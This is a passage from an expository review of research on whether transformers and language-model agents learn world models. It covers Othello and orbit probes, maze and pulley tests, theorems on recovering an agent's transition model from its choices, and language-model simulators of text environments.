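*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) went further than adding detours to a familiar task and changed the task itself. It measured a network's inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when several fit the data. Suppose an agent has seen which of ten files were safe to delete. It could generalize by file name or by whether any service still reads the file, and both rules might fit all ten cases. The rule it adopts will determine what it does with an eleventh file.

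Their inductive bias probe differs from the probes in the Othello study because it never looks at internal activity. For Othello, it works like this:

1. Take 100 sequences of moves and work out the board that each one leads to.
2. Give every different board a random label, 0 or 1. Sequences that lead to the same board get the same label.
3. Train a copy of the network a little further on these 100 examples.
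4. Have that copy label sequences that were not among the examples.
5. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

For a board that was not among the examples, neither label is right or wrong. But if the network generalizes by board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, whatever it is. Sequences that lead to different boards should often get different labels. Let φ(x) be the state that sequence *x* leads to, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label given to it by the copy trained on dataset *D*. The two scores are

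$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x_i)=\hat m_D(x_j)\;\middle|\;\phi(x_i)=\phi(x_j)\right]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x_i)=\hat m_D(x_j)\;\middle|\;\phi(x_i)\neq\phi(x_j)\right]$$

R-IB is high if the network treats sequences that lead to the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. Both scores are needed because a network that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R-IB. The team rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

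A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for equal boards and 0.62 for different ones, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained transformer had learned to make legal moves almost perfectly, but it had no stronger tendency to generalize by board than the other one.

The networks seem to generalize partly based on which moves are legal. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the transformer was worse at distinguishing such boards (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). In a related test, a network that had been trained only to predict legal moves was then trained to write out the board. It often got squares wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right, since the other details of the board had been irrelevant to its original task.

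Othello training still helped with other tasks. When the team trained transformers to predict which colour had more discs on the board, the one already trained on Othello reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the one without that training. So the network had information about the board that further training could use, even though it didn't generalize by board position from 100 arbitrary labels. The inductive bias probe is a demanding test, and a low score doesn't prove that a network has no model of the board.

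### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

The team's best-known experiment was about planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to other problems:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance *r* between them, and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn the law of force that Newton used to explain them.

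The network was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers applied the inductive bias probe, using simple functions of the state instead of random labels, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

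They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force itself. On our own solar system, with 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. Five samples produced five different laws, all wrong. One was

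$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't include distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true state, and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So the examples contained enough information to find the law.

The researchers also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't retrain these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values. It didn't identify the values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the earlier ones but also wrong.

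All three models can state Newton's law when asked. Applying it here would also have been easy. The masses in each system are fixed, so force times distance squared is constant, and a single example is enough to find every other value. The models seem either not to have recognized that the law applied or not to have carried out the arithmetic. The second explanation is plausible because the prompt mentioned no tool for calculating and each answer required hundreds of numbers. With only five solar systems and one style of prompt, the test can't show which explanation is right.

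### How changes to the network produced Newtonian forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied that the orbit network had failed because of how its original researchers set it up. Liu and colleagues made three changes, none of which built the law of gravity into the network.

The first change concerned how coordinates were represented. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. A transformer starts training with no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was a blurred cloud, and inaccurate distances make it hard to learn a law that depends on distance.

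They measured the problem in a simpler setting, using points that move back and forth along a line. With *V* bins and *D* training symbols, the error in the network's internal map followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect map. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Their solution was to use fewer bins, or to drop the bins and give the network ordinary continuous coordinates.

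Continuous coordinates caused a new problem. Small errors in each prediction fed into the next, until simulated planets crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, the continuous version predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

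Even so, the network's model was closer to Kepler's, which describes the shape of an orbit, than to Newton's, which explains it by a force. With the previous 100 positions as input, linear probes could recover the shape of the ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. They recovered the force less accurately, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. The third change limited the network to the two latest positions, which reversed the result, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

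Newton's laws explain why two positions make the difference. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration caused by gravity. A network that sees only $\vec r_t$ and $\vec r_{t-1}$ has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration, so it has to work that out. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

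The reply shows that a transformer can learn to represent forces, and that its input format and memory length affect whether it does. It also weakens any general conclusion from the original failure. But the new task was easier because Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, whereas the suns in the original study varied tenfold. If the sun's mass is unknown, two positions aren't enough to find the acceleration, because a heavier sun would bend the same path more sharply. The two-position network therefore could not have solved the original problem.

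Their evidence also comes from linear probes, so it has the same problem as the evidence about the Othello board. A linear probe can show that the network's activity contains information about the force, but not that the network would use this information in a new task. The inductive bias probe tested for such use.

However, networks with longer memories predicted orbits more accurately, so which model is better depends on the purpose. A fitted ellipse, like the orrery in Mitchell's spectrum, is enough to predict where the planets will be, but predicting the effect of a heavier Sun requires a model of the gravitational force.

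Liu and colleagues tested no large language models, so the reply leaves the question open for those models. Language models also break numbers and words into separate symbols, although they train on far more varied data. Nor can an agent limit its memory to the last two steps, because at step 40 of a job it may need to know what it did at step 12.

### The same maze in two formats

Because commercial language models are hard to retrain, researchers can instead describe one situation to them in two ways and check whether the answers agree. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, did this with small mazes. One format listed every pair of connected cells, and the other drew the maze as rows of characters, with symbols for walls and open paths. The models had to give the shortest route between opposite corners. The results below are for the smallest mazes, five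 cells by five, with the models instructed to reason step by step.

| Model | List of connections | Grid of characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30% | 32% |

Accuracy fell further in larger mazes. At nine by nine, Gemini solved 42 per cent of the mazes presented as lists and 14 per cent of those presented as grids. GPT-5 mini showed no such gap because it did badly on both. A model that turned either format into the same internal map should do about equally well on both, so the team concluded that the models rely on methods tied to a particular format.

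The format may not be the whole explanation. A list states the connections, while a grid leaves the model to work them out by counting along rows and columns. But the grid scores are also suspiciously similar across models. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its score on the lists from 8 to 86 per cent but left its score on the grids at exactly 34. The researchers accepted only answers that matched the reference route, although their mazes contained loops and could have several good routes. The format or the scoring may therefore partly explain why the grid scores stayed low.

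Reasoning made just as big a difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. It solved 78 per cent of the five-by-five lists when instructed to reason, and none without those instructions. Whatever model of the maze it used, it seems to have built it while writing out its reasoning. A model built this way might not show up in the network's activity before Haiku starts to write.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also asked models the same question about a maze twice, with two other questions in between. Gemini usually repeated its whole search, while Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis. They take repeated work as a sign that models don't accumulate knowledge of the maze. Repeating the search may equally be a sensible precaution, and it is weaker evidence than the difference between formats.

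### Pulleys that look right but do nothing

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave language models diagrams of pulley systems, written as code, and asked about mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. In the first experiment, the true value was a whole number from one to five. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 26 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The models' estimates mostly followed the number of pulleys. This is a reasonable shortcut, because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage, and Robertson and Wolff looked for the point at which it stops working.

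The second experiment paired a working system with a jumble of the same parts. Four models picked the working system 81 per cent of the time on average, so they must have been using more than the number of pulleys. But their explanations were often wrong. In one response, GPT-4's reason for choosing the working system was that it had more pulleys, although both systems had three.

In an earlier conference abstract, *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), Robertson and Wolff reported only these two experiments and presented them as a challenge to the idea that language models merely predict text. In the third experiment, which they added later, the parts of the useless system were connected in a plausible way but passed no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus chose correctly only 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

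The models could apparently detect disorder, but they couldn't follow the rope to see whether pulling it would lift anything. An agent that judges options this way would reject obviously broken plans but accept broken plans that look orderly. The plan to delete the second copy of the customer files looks orderly because every step seems routine and the flaw is in how the steps connect. The study used models from 2023 and 2024, so its results don't show how well current models would do.

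### How far do the results apply to current agents?

The error rates of the small taxi and orbit networks don't carry over to language-model agents. Those networks learned from one kind of data and had to answer without reasoning first. A language-model agent has learned from text about maps, gravity and file systems, can reason before it acts, and can often use a tool. A sensible agent asked to drive across Manhattan with some streets closed would query a route planner that contains the real map. It could also write a short program to calculate the force on a planet, if it recognized the problem.

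Some findings are more likely to apply to language models. The first is that good results on familiar cases are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. The taxi network trained on shortest routes was nearly perfect until something forced it off its route. Varied training helped a great deal, and language models' training is varied too, which is a reason to expect more from them than from networks trained only on expert play or ideal routes. But training on records of successful work may have the same weakness as training on shortest routes, because those records seldom show how to recover from an odd situation.

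The orbit test on language models and the gap between Claude's scores with and without reasoning both suggest that a model can have information without using it. An agent might know that services sometimes write to their own copies of files, but fail to apply this knowledge when a cheaper option appears.

None of these experiments tested a current frontier agent with its tools. Researchers have begun to look for internal maps in language models that act as agents in grid worlds, and Richens and colleagues try to recover a world model from an agent's choices alone. The idea behind the same-place test may be more practical for a company deciding whether to trust an agent, because it requires no access to the model's internals. The company could describe its storage system once as a list of files and services and once as a diagram, and each time ask the agent how likely it is that deleting the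 second copy would lose data. If the agent answers 6 per cent for the list and 26 per cent for the diagram, at least one estimate is wrong.

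## Does success at many goals prove that an agent has a world model?

Companies that deploy an agent can rarely inspect its internal activity, so probes are of little use to them, but they can observe which goals it achieves. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals in one environment, it must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each result there. An observer can recover those probabilities from the agent's choices. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained, so it would also apply to language-model agents if they and their surroundings meet its conditions.

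Earlier theorems proved less. A well-known one appears in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and colleagues object that a "model" in that theorem can be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Savage's theory of rational choice shows that a sufficiently consistent agent acts as if it held certain beliefs, but those beliefs may be false, whereas the newer theorem is about the true probabilities.

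### The conditions and the error bound

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full current state and is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

A goal is made up of simple parts, each of which is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Several parts can be combined in a fixed order, and the number of parts in that sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also include alternatives, like the maintenance robot's choice between repairing a machine and alerting an engineer.

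Even a perfect agent sometimes fails through bad luck, so the theorem compares the agent with a perfect one. If the agent's failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving any goal of depth *n* or less is at least (1 − δ) times the perfect agent's chance. For example, if δ = 0.1 and a perfect agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

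Let *P* be the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s'*, and $\hat P$ the estimate that the observer recovers from the agent's choices. For any depth *n* above 1,

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The possible error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals.

### How bets reveal a probability

Suppose an agent looks after a service that doesn't always restart cleanly. The true probability of a clean restart is 0.6, and an observer wants to find out whether the agent has learned this. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways:

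- press button A, then restart the service 25 times with at most *k* clean restarts;
- press button B, then restart the service 25 times with more than *k* clean restarts.

The buttons don't affect the service, and the agent can't influence how a restart turns out. Its only real decision is which button to press, which amounts to a bet on how many restarts will be clean. The goal has a depth of 51, with one part for the button and two for each restart (doing it and getting the required result).

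The observer repeats the question with different values of *k* and only needs to see which button the agent presses. The chance of at most 14 clean restarts is 0.41, so button B is the better bet at *k* = 14. The chance of at most 15 is 0.58, so button A is the better bet at *k* = 15. An agent that always takes the better bet therefore switches from B to A at 15, and the observer divides 15 by 25 to get 0.6. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and result recovers the whole transition model.

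With δ = 0.1, an imperfect agent can take the worse bet only where that bet's chance of winning is at least 90 per cent of the better one's, so its mistakes must lie close to the true switching point. Here they can't change where the agent switches, because at both 14 and 15 the worse bet has less than three quarters of the better one's chance. The formula, which limits the error such mistakes can cause, would still allow an error of 0.103, so it can overstate the error quite a bit.

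The observer recovers information that the agent's choices contain. Richens and colleagues note that this doesn't show how the agent uses the information, or whether it plans with it. An enormous table that listed the right button for every question would also contain a world model in this sense. Evidence from probes similarly doesn't settle how an agent uses the information they find.

### Rare disasters can go unlearned

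For *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.105 for a transition with a probability of 0.5, and about 0.021 for one with a probability of 0.01. The second error is smaller, but it is about twice the true probability. An agent could therefore meet every condition of the theorem while its choices implied that a one-in-a-hundred event never happens, or that it happens three times as often as it does.

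Suppose one restart in a hundred corrupts the customer database. In 25 restarts, the chance of no corruption is 0.78. An agent that knows the true corruption rate will therefore bet on "at most *k* corruptions" for every *k*, including zero, and so will an agent that thinks corruption is impossible. A perfect bettor gives the same answers for any probability up to about 2.7 per cent, so the observer records all these probabilities as zero.

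These bets can distinguish a 1 per cent chance of corruption from zero only if there are at least 69 restarts, because at least one corruption becomes more likely than not at that number. With 69 restarts, the goal has a depth of 139. To guarantee an error of no more than half a percentage point with δ = 0.1, the formula requires a depth of 881.

The bound is only an upper limit, so an agent may know much more than the bound guarantees. A language model may have read that restarts can corrupt databases, but its success at ordinary jobs wouldn't show this. If a company regards lost data as far worse than an unchanged bill, it most needs the agent to know how likely a restart is to lose data, and a long record of success doesn't establish that the agent knows this.

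### Testing the method on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Depth of goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
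|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error at every depth. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 made little difference, probably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned rather than from how the researchers recovered it.

All the agents did as badly as possible on some goals, so none of them met the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The recovery method still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents also do well on some goals and badly on others. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit transition model and plan with it. The experiment is a fair test of the recovery method, which had no access to that model, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would develop one.

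### Agents with only immediate goals

Success at one-step goals reveals much less. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action, even though its choices put no limits on any individual transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If one restart command works 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, the right choice is the same as if they worked 2 per cent and 1 per cent. The bets avoid this problem by comparing a probability with a number, such as 15 out of 25.

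A bare ranking like this can be enough for a simple choice, but not when the agent has to weigh a higher chance of success against a small chance of serious harm, or choose between one hard step and three easy ones.

### Random choices and hidden states

Language-model agents usually violate two of the theorem's conditions, because they choose their words partly at random and seldom see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state.

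An agent that chooses at random could simply toss a coin between buttons A and B. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so the coin wins half the time, which is always at least half as good as the better bet. An agent with δ = 0.5 may therefore know nothing. Cifuentes proved that this escape closes when δ is below 0.5, because the agent must then favour the better bet whenever the gap between the two is large enough. The observer looks for the point where its preference changes. With *N* attempts, the error is at most

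$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac{1}{N},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.19 for a transition with probability 0.5, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. For a transition with probability 0.01, it is about 0.087, so the guarantee is even weaker for rare events.

The result for hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as many times as it has to. It only has to get the first choice between A and B right, and for that it must know *P*. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without noticing, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

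It also matters that these goals refer to the true state, because an agent could perfectly achieve goals about its observations without knowing the underlying world. A company's goals are usually about the true state, such as whether customer data are intact, but it often measures success by what is easy to observe, such as a passed test or a dashboard with no warnings. An agent that always keeps the dashboard free of warnings may have learned only how the dashboard behaves.

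Goals about observations still require a good memory. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), agents bet on what they will observe after taking certain actions. If two histories lead to different probabilities for those observations, an agent that treats the histories alike will lose bets it could have won. An agent must therefore distinguish them to keep its average loss low. In the storage example, an agent that had forgotten that it repointed a service at step 12 would lose bets about what happens after a later deletion. However, even perfect answers to evenly balanced bets don't generally reveal the probabilities. The observer has to vary the threshold to find them, as with *k* above.

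Cifuentes also simplified the questions. "At most 12 clean restarts out of 25" covers almost 17 million different sequences of results, and the original theorem requires the agent to be competent at goals that combine all of them. In his version, the agent chooses between only two sequences at a time. For example, if a restart fails with probability 0.2, the agent should prefer betting on seven clean restarts in a row (0.21) to betting on a single failure (0.20), but should prefer the single failure to eight clean restarts (0.17). Those two choices imply that the failure probability is between about 0.188 and 0.203.

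### When an agent is competent only in places

The demand for competence at every goal up to a given depth is a more serious difficulty. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 as goals become deeper. Their proof covers deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Suppose such an agent does a job 99 per cent as well as the best possible agent, and its goal is to do the job many times, returning to the start after each one. Its chance of success relative to the best agent's is at most 0.99 to the power of the number of repetitions, which is below 0.9 after 11 repetitions and below 0.5 after 69.

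This limits one consequence of the original theorem. Richens and colleagues noted that even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned a highly accurate model if it stays within that rate at great enough depth. That is true, but an imperfect agent of this kind will eventually exceed any given failure rate as depth increases. The theorem remains useful at moderate depths, where an agent may still meet the condition on its failure rate.

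Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They use bets whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability, and ask whether the agent chooses well enough on those bets, whatever it does elsewhere. Each bet is between exactly *r* occurrences in *N* attempts and exactly *r* + 1. If the agent passes, and δ is below 0.5, the error for that transition is at most

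$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P)$$

With 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.055 for a probability of 0.5, roughly half the original bound. For a probability of 0.01, it gives about 0.025, slightly worse than the original bound, so looking at transitions one by one doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters.

To decide whether the agent has passed, the observer also needs the true probability or a good estimate of it, perhaps from a simulator or logs. The procedure therefore checks what the agent has learned about actions whose effects someone has already measured. It can't check the agent on an untried action until someone tests that action.

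In one of their tests, an agent planned routes through a maze with 625 states, using an incomplete map it had learned from random walks. When the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the audit, the agent often got stuck in loops. Like the agents in the earlier experiment, this agent had an explicit model by design, so the test shows only that the audit can separate the reliable parts of a model from the unreliable ones.

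When an agent performs badly, an observer can't tell why from its behaviour. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent fails at a set of goals, an observer can construct a false world in which the same choices would have been good. The agent may believe in that false world, or it may know the real one and plan badly. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about transitions that fail the audit.

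### What follows for language-model agents

The theorem makes it hard to argue that a language-model agent could become good at nearly everything in some environment without learning how that environment works. Anyone who thinks these agents lack a transition model should expect them to fail at some kinds of goals. Marcus and LeCun do expect that, so the theorem doesn't refute them. Part of the dispute then becomes a question of how broad the agents' competence is.

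Failure is much weaker evidence that an agent lacks a world model than success is that it has one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn a good world model and still fail because it plans badly, and that their method might then not recover that model. The theorem also treats the agent as a single unit, so the recovered knowledge might be in a database or route planner that the harness provides rather than in the language model.

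The theorem's main limitation for judging new options is that it varies the goals but keeps the environment and its actions fixed. An agent that meets its conditions has the information to judge a new sequence of familiar steps, because it has learned what each step does in each state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has this information for a new kind of action, or for a system that has changed since the agent learned it. Richens and colleagues combine their result with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt to conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. For example, as long as two facts change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody changes one of them separately.

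The proof requires that every state be reachable from every other, so that the agent can return and try again, 25 times in the example above. This condition is also a poor fit for irreversible decisions, such as deleting the only current copy of a customer's records. A company could meet the condition by letting the agent work on a duplicate and resetting it after each attempt, but the result would then apply only to the duplicate.

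Only testing can show whether any current agent meets the premise. Neither Richens and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested a language model. A high benchmark score isn't enough, because it averages over a particular set of tasks and gives little evidence about transitions that those tasks never depend on. Checking the premise directly would take a lot of work. The toy environment with 20 states and 5 actions already has 2,000 transition probabilities, and nobody could list all the states of a company's cloud account.

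## How well do language models predict what an action will do?

Researchers can also test a transition model directly, rather than inferring its accuracy from an agent's successes. They give a language model a state and an action, ask it to predict the next state, and compare the prediction with what happens. In the storage example, the state might be a list of files and services, and the action might be a command that deletes the second copy. The correct answer is then whatever the system reports after the command runs.

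A language-model agent usually receives the next state as text, such as a web page, the output of a command or a customer's reply. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models built to predict that state, distinguishes predicting all of it from predicting only what changes. Predicting the whole state suits short descriptions of a room, while predicting only the changes suits web pages, where a click may alter a few words out of thousands.

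Predictions are hard to score because two different texts can describe the same state. The strictest method, exact match, counts a correct prediction as wrong if the wording differs. Other methods count shared words, measure how close the two texts are in meaning, or ask another language model to judge. Scores from different methods aren't comparable.

The type of model tested also matters. General models such as GPT-5 get a prompt and perhaps a few examples, while trained simulators are language models trained further on records of what actions did in particular environments. Most agents in use today rely on general models, so high scores by trained simulators don't show how well those agents predict what an action will do.

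### How small errors add up

A plan with several steps needs several predictions in a row, each starting from the state that the last one produced. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *q* to the power *n*. For 95 per cent accuracy over ten steps,

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

So two in five ten-step forecasts would contain a mistake. Over twenty steps, nearly two in three would.

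In practice, prediction errors are seldom independent. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026), which proposes a separate model of what the agent believes, points out that a wrong prediction stays in the text the model uses for later predictions, so one mistake can cause others. But a mistake may concern a detail that never matters again. In *PatchWorld* (2026), which builds world models as programs, the simplest version's word-overlap score fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.40 after five.

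Prediction errors build up only while an agent imagines steps without taking them. Once it acts, it can replace its prediction with the result it observes. The most common remedy is therefore to keep imagined sequences short, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). This works well when the agent can undo its actions, but badly when an irreversible step causes harm that appears only much later.

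### One step ahead in five text environments

Early tests mostly covered a single step in a narrow setting. In 2024, for example, Wang, Todd and colleagues prompted language models for the changes that actions caused in text games. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, tested both general models and trained simulators, over single steps and whole tasks, in five environments:

- ALFWorld, where an agent finds and moves household objects;
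- SciWorld, which sets simple science tasks;
- TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games;
- WebShop, a simulated online shop;
- StableToolBench, where an agent calls software tools.

To train the simulators, the team recorded GPT-4o acting in the environments, collecting 40,000 episodes for each of the first three and 70,000 for WebShop. They also used 160,000 existing examples of tool calls. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the response to each action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real text exactly and identified whether the task was now complete.

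| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a simulator | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

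The small trained model beat both general models everywhere, but the gap overstates the difference in understanding. Three examples raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13 to 49 per cent. So few examples can't teach a model much about science tasks, but they show it how the environment phrases its responses. Wording therefore probably caused much of GPT-5's original error, and the simulators' training had also taught them that wording.

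The zeros for StableToolBench have a different cause. A tool's reply often contains data that a general model has no access to, however well it understands what the tool does. Even when predictions were scored by the words they shared with the real reply, no general model got above 14 per cent, while the trained Qwen model reached 79.

The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld also depended on giving the models a full description of each starting position, which can include things an agent wouldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts the effect of an action when the model already knows the situation. The agent with the storage bill, however, has to find out for itself that one service writes to its own copy every night.

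### From single steps to whole tasks

For the longer test, seven general models acted as agents in a simulator, which supplied every response in place of the real environment. The team then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment and divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the agents' actions succeeded equally often whether they worked from the simulator's predictions or in the real environment.

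With the Qwen simulator, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. Single-step accuracy would not have predicted this order. In TextWorld, accuracy was 70.6 per cent per step. If errors were independent, only 3 per cent of ten-step sequences would be error-free. Most of the mismatches must therefore have been harmless, perhaps different descriptions of the same room.

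WebShop had the better single-step score but the worse ratio, because an agent's later choices depended on search results that the simulator had to make up. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1.

Some errors made plans look better than they were. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the simulator, but the same actions succeeded in only 69 per cent of the real games. It won 97 per cent when it played the real games directly. An agent that tests risky plans in such a simulator would accept some that fail in the real environment.

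### New rooms and new behaviour

*From Word to World* also tested the simulators on ALFWorld homes with altered layouts or room types that were not in the training data. Agents succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real versions, so the simulators had not merely memorized floor plans. However, the agents were still doing the same sorts of chores with the same actions.

The simulators were less reliable on behaviour missing from their training data, which is closer to a novel option. They had learned from GPT-4o's episodes, and with a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, the ratio often fell below 0.70. The team thinks this is because weak agents take actions that don't serve the task, and such actions rarely appear in a competent agent's records.

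A test in SciWorld compared a simulator trained on 4,000 episodes from GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini was not among the four, but its ratio was higher with the second simulator, at 0.81 rather than 0.49. This fits the taxi experiment, where varied training also helped. But the ratio for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also outside the training data, fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Across the four agents left out of the training data, the average success rate of the replays barely changed, from 33.3 to 33.7 per cent.

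The amount of data needed depends on how open the environment is. Accuracy stopped improving at around 20,000 episodes in the three rule-governed environments and at around 70,000 in WebShop. For tool calls, it was still improving at 160,000. A company's cloud account is more like the tool calls than the rule-governed environments.

### Checking before an irreversible purchase

In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so an agent can't correct a wrong purchase. Before checking out, agents could use the simulator to predict the result. They checked out only if it predicted success and otherwise kept shopping, with a limit on how many times they could run this check.

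All seven agents did better with checking. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 34.9 per cent with up to ten checks. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent with up to two checks, but only to 25.6 per cent with up to fifty. The strongest agents gained less, at most 2.8 points for GPT-5 and 4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's WebShop scores are all whole percentages, which suggests it was tested on about 100 tasks, so a gain of 4 points could be chance.

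The team thinks running many checks stops helping because each one adds text that changes how the agent behaves. Errors in the simulator may also contribute. If it wrongly approves one bad purchase in ten and its errors are independent, an agent that tries ten bad purchases has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The same problem arises when an agent picks the idea with the highest estimate from many, because that estimate may be high by mistake.

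The predictions helped most when the agent was only moderately capable, when it used them just before a step it couldn't undo, and when it didn't keep requesting predictions until one was favorable. A thousand successful simulated episodes also trained a small agent about as well as a thousand real ones.

### General models do better when they can look things up

Companies seldom have a simulator trained on their own systems. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) got much better predictions from general models by letting them inspect the real system. Before predicting what a hypothetical action would produce, the model can read files, search databases and check logs, but it can't change anything. It can also run short programs to work out an exact result, such as the text of a document after a replacement.

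They compared this with a method that gives the model a fixed description of the environment and asks for the prediction in one go. In both cases, the predictions guided an agent through a task without touching the live system. These are the success rates when GPT-5.4 made the predictions and the agent simulated a single attempt:

| Tasks | Prediction in one go | Prediction after lookups |
|---|---|---|
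| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 5% | 49% |
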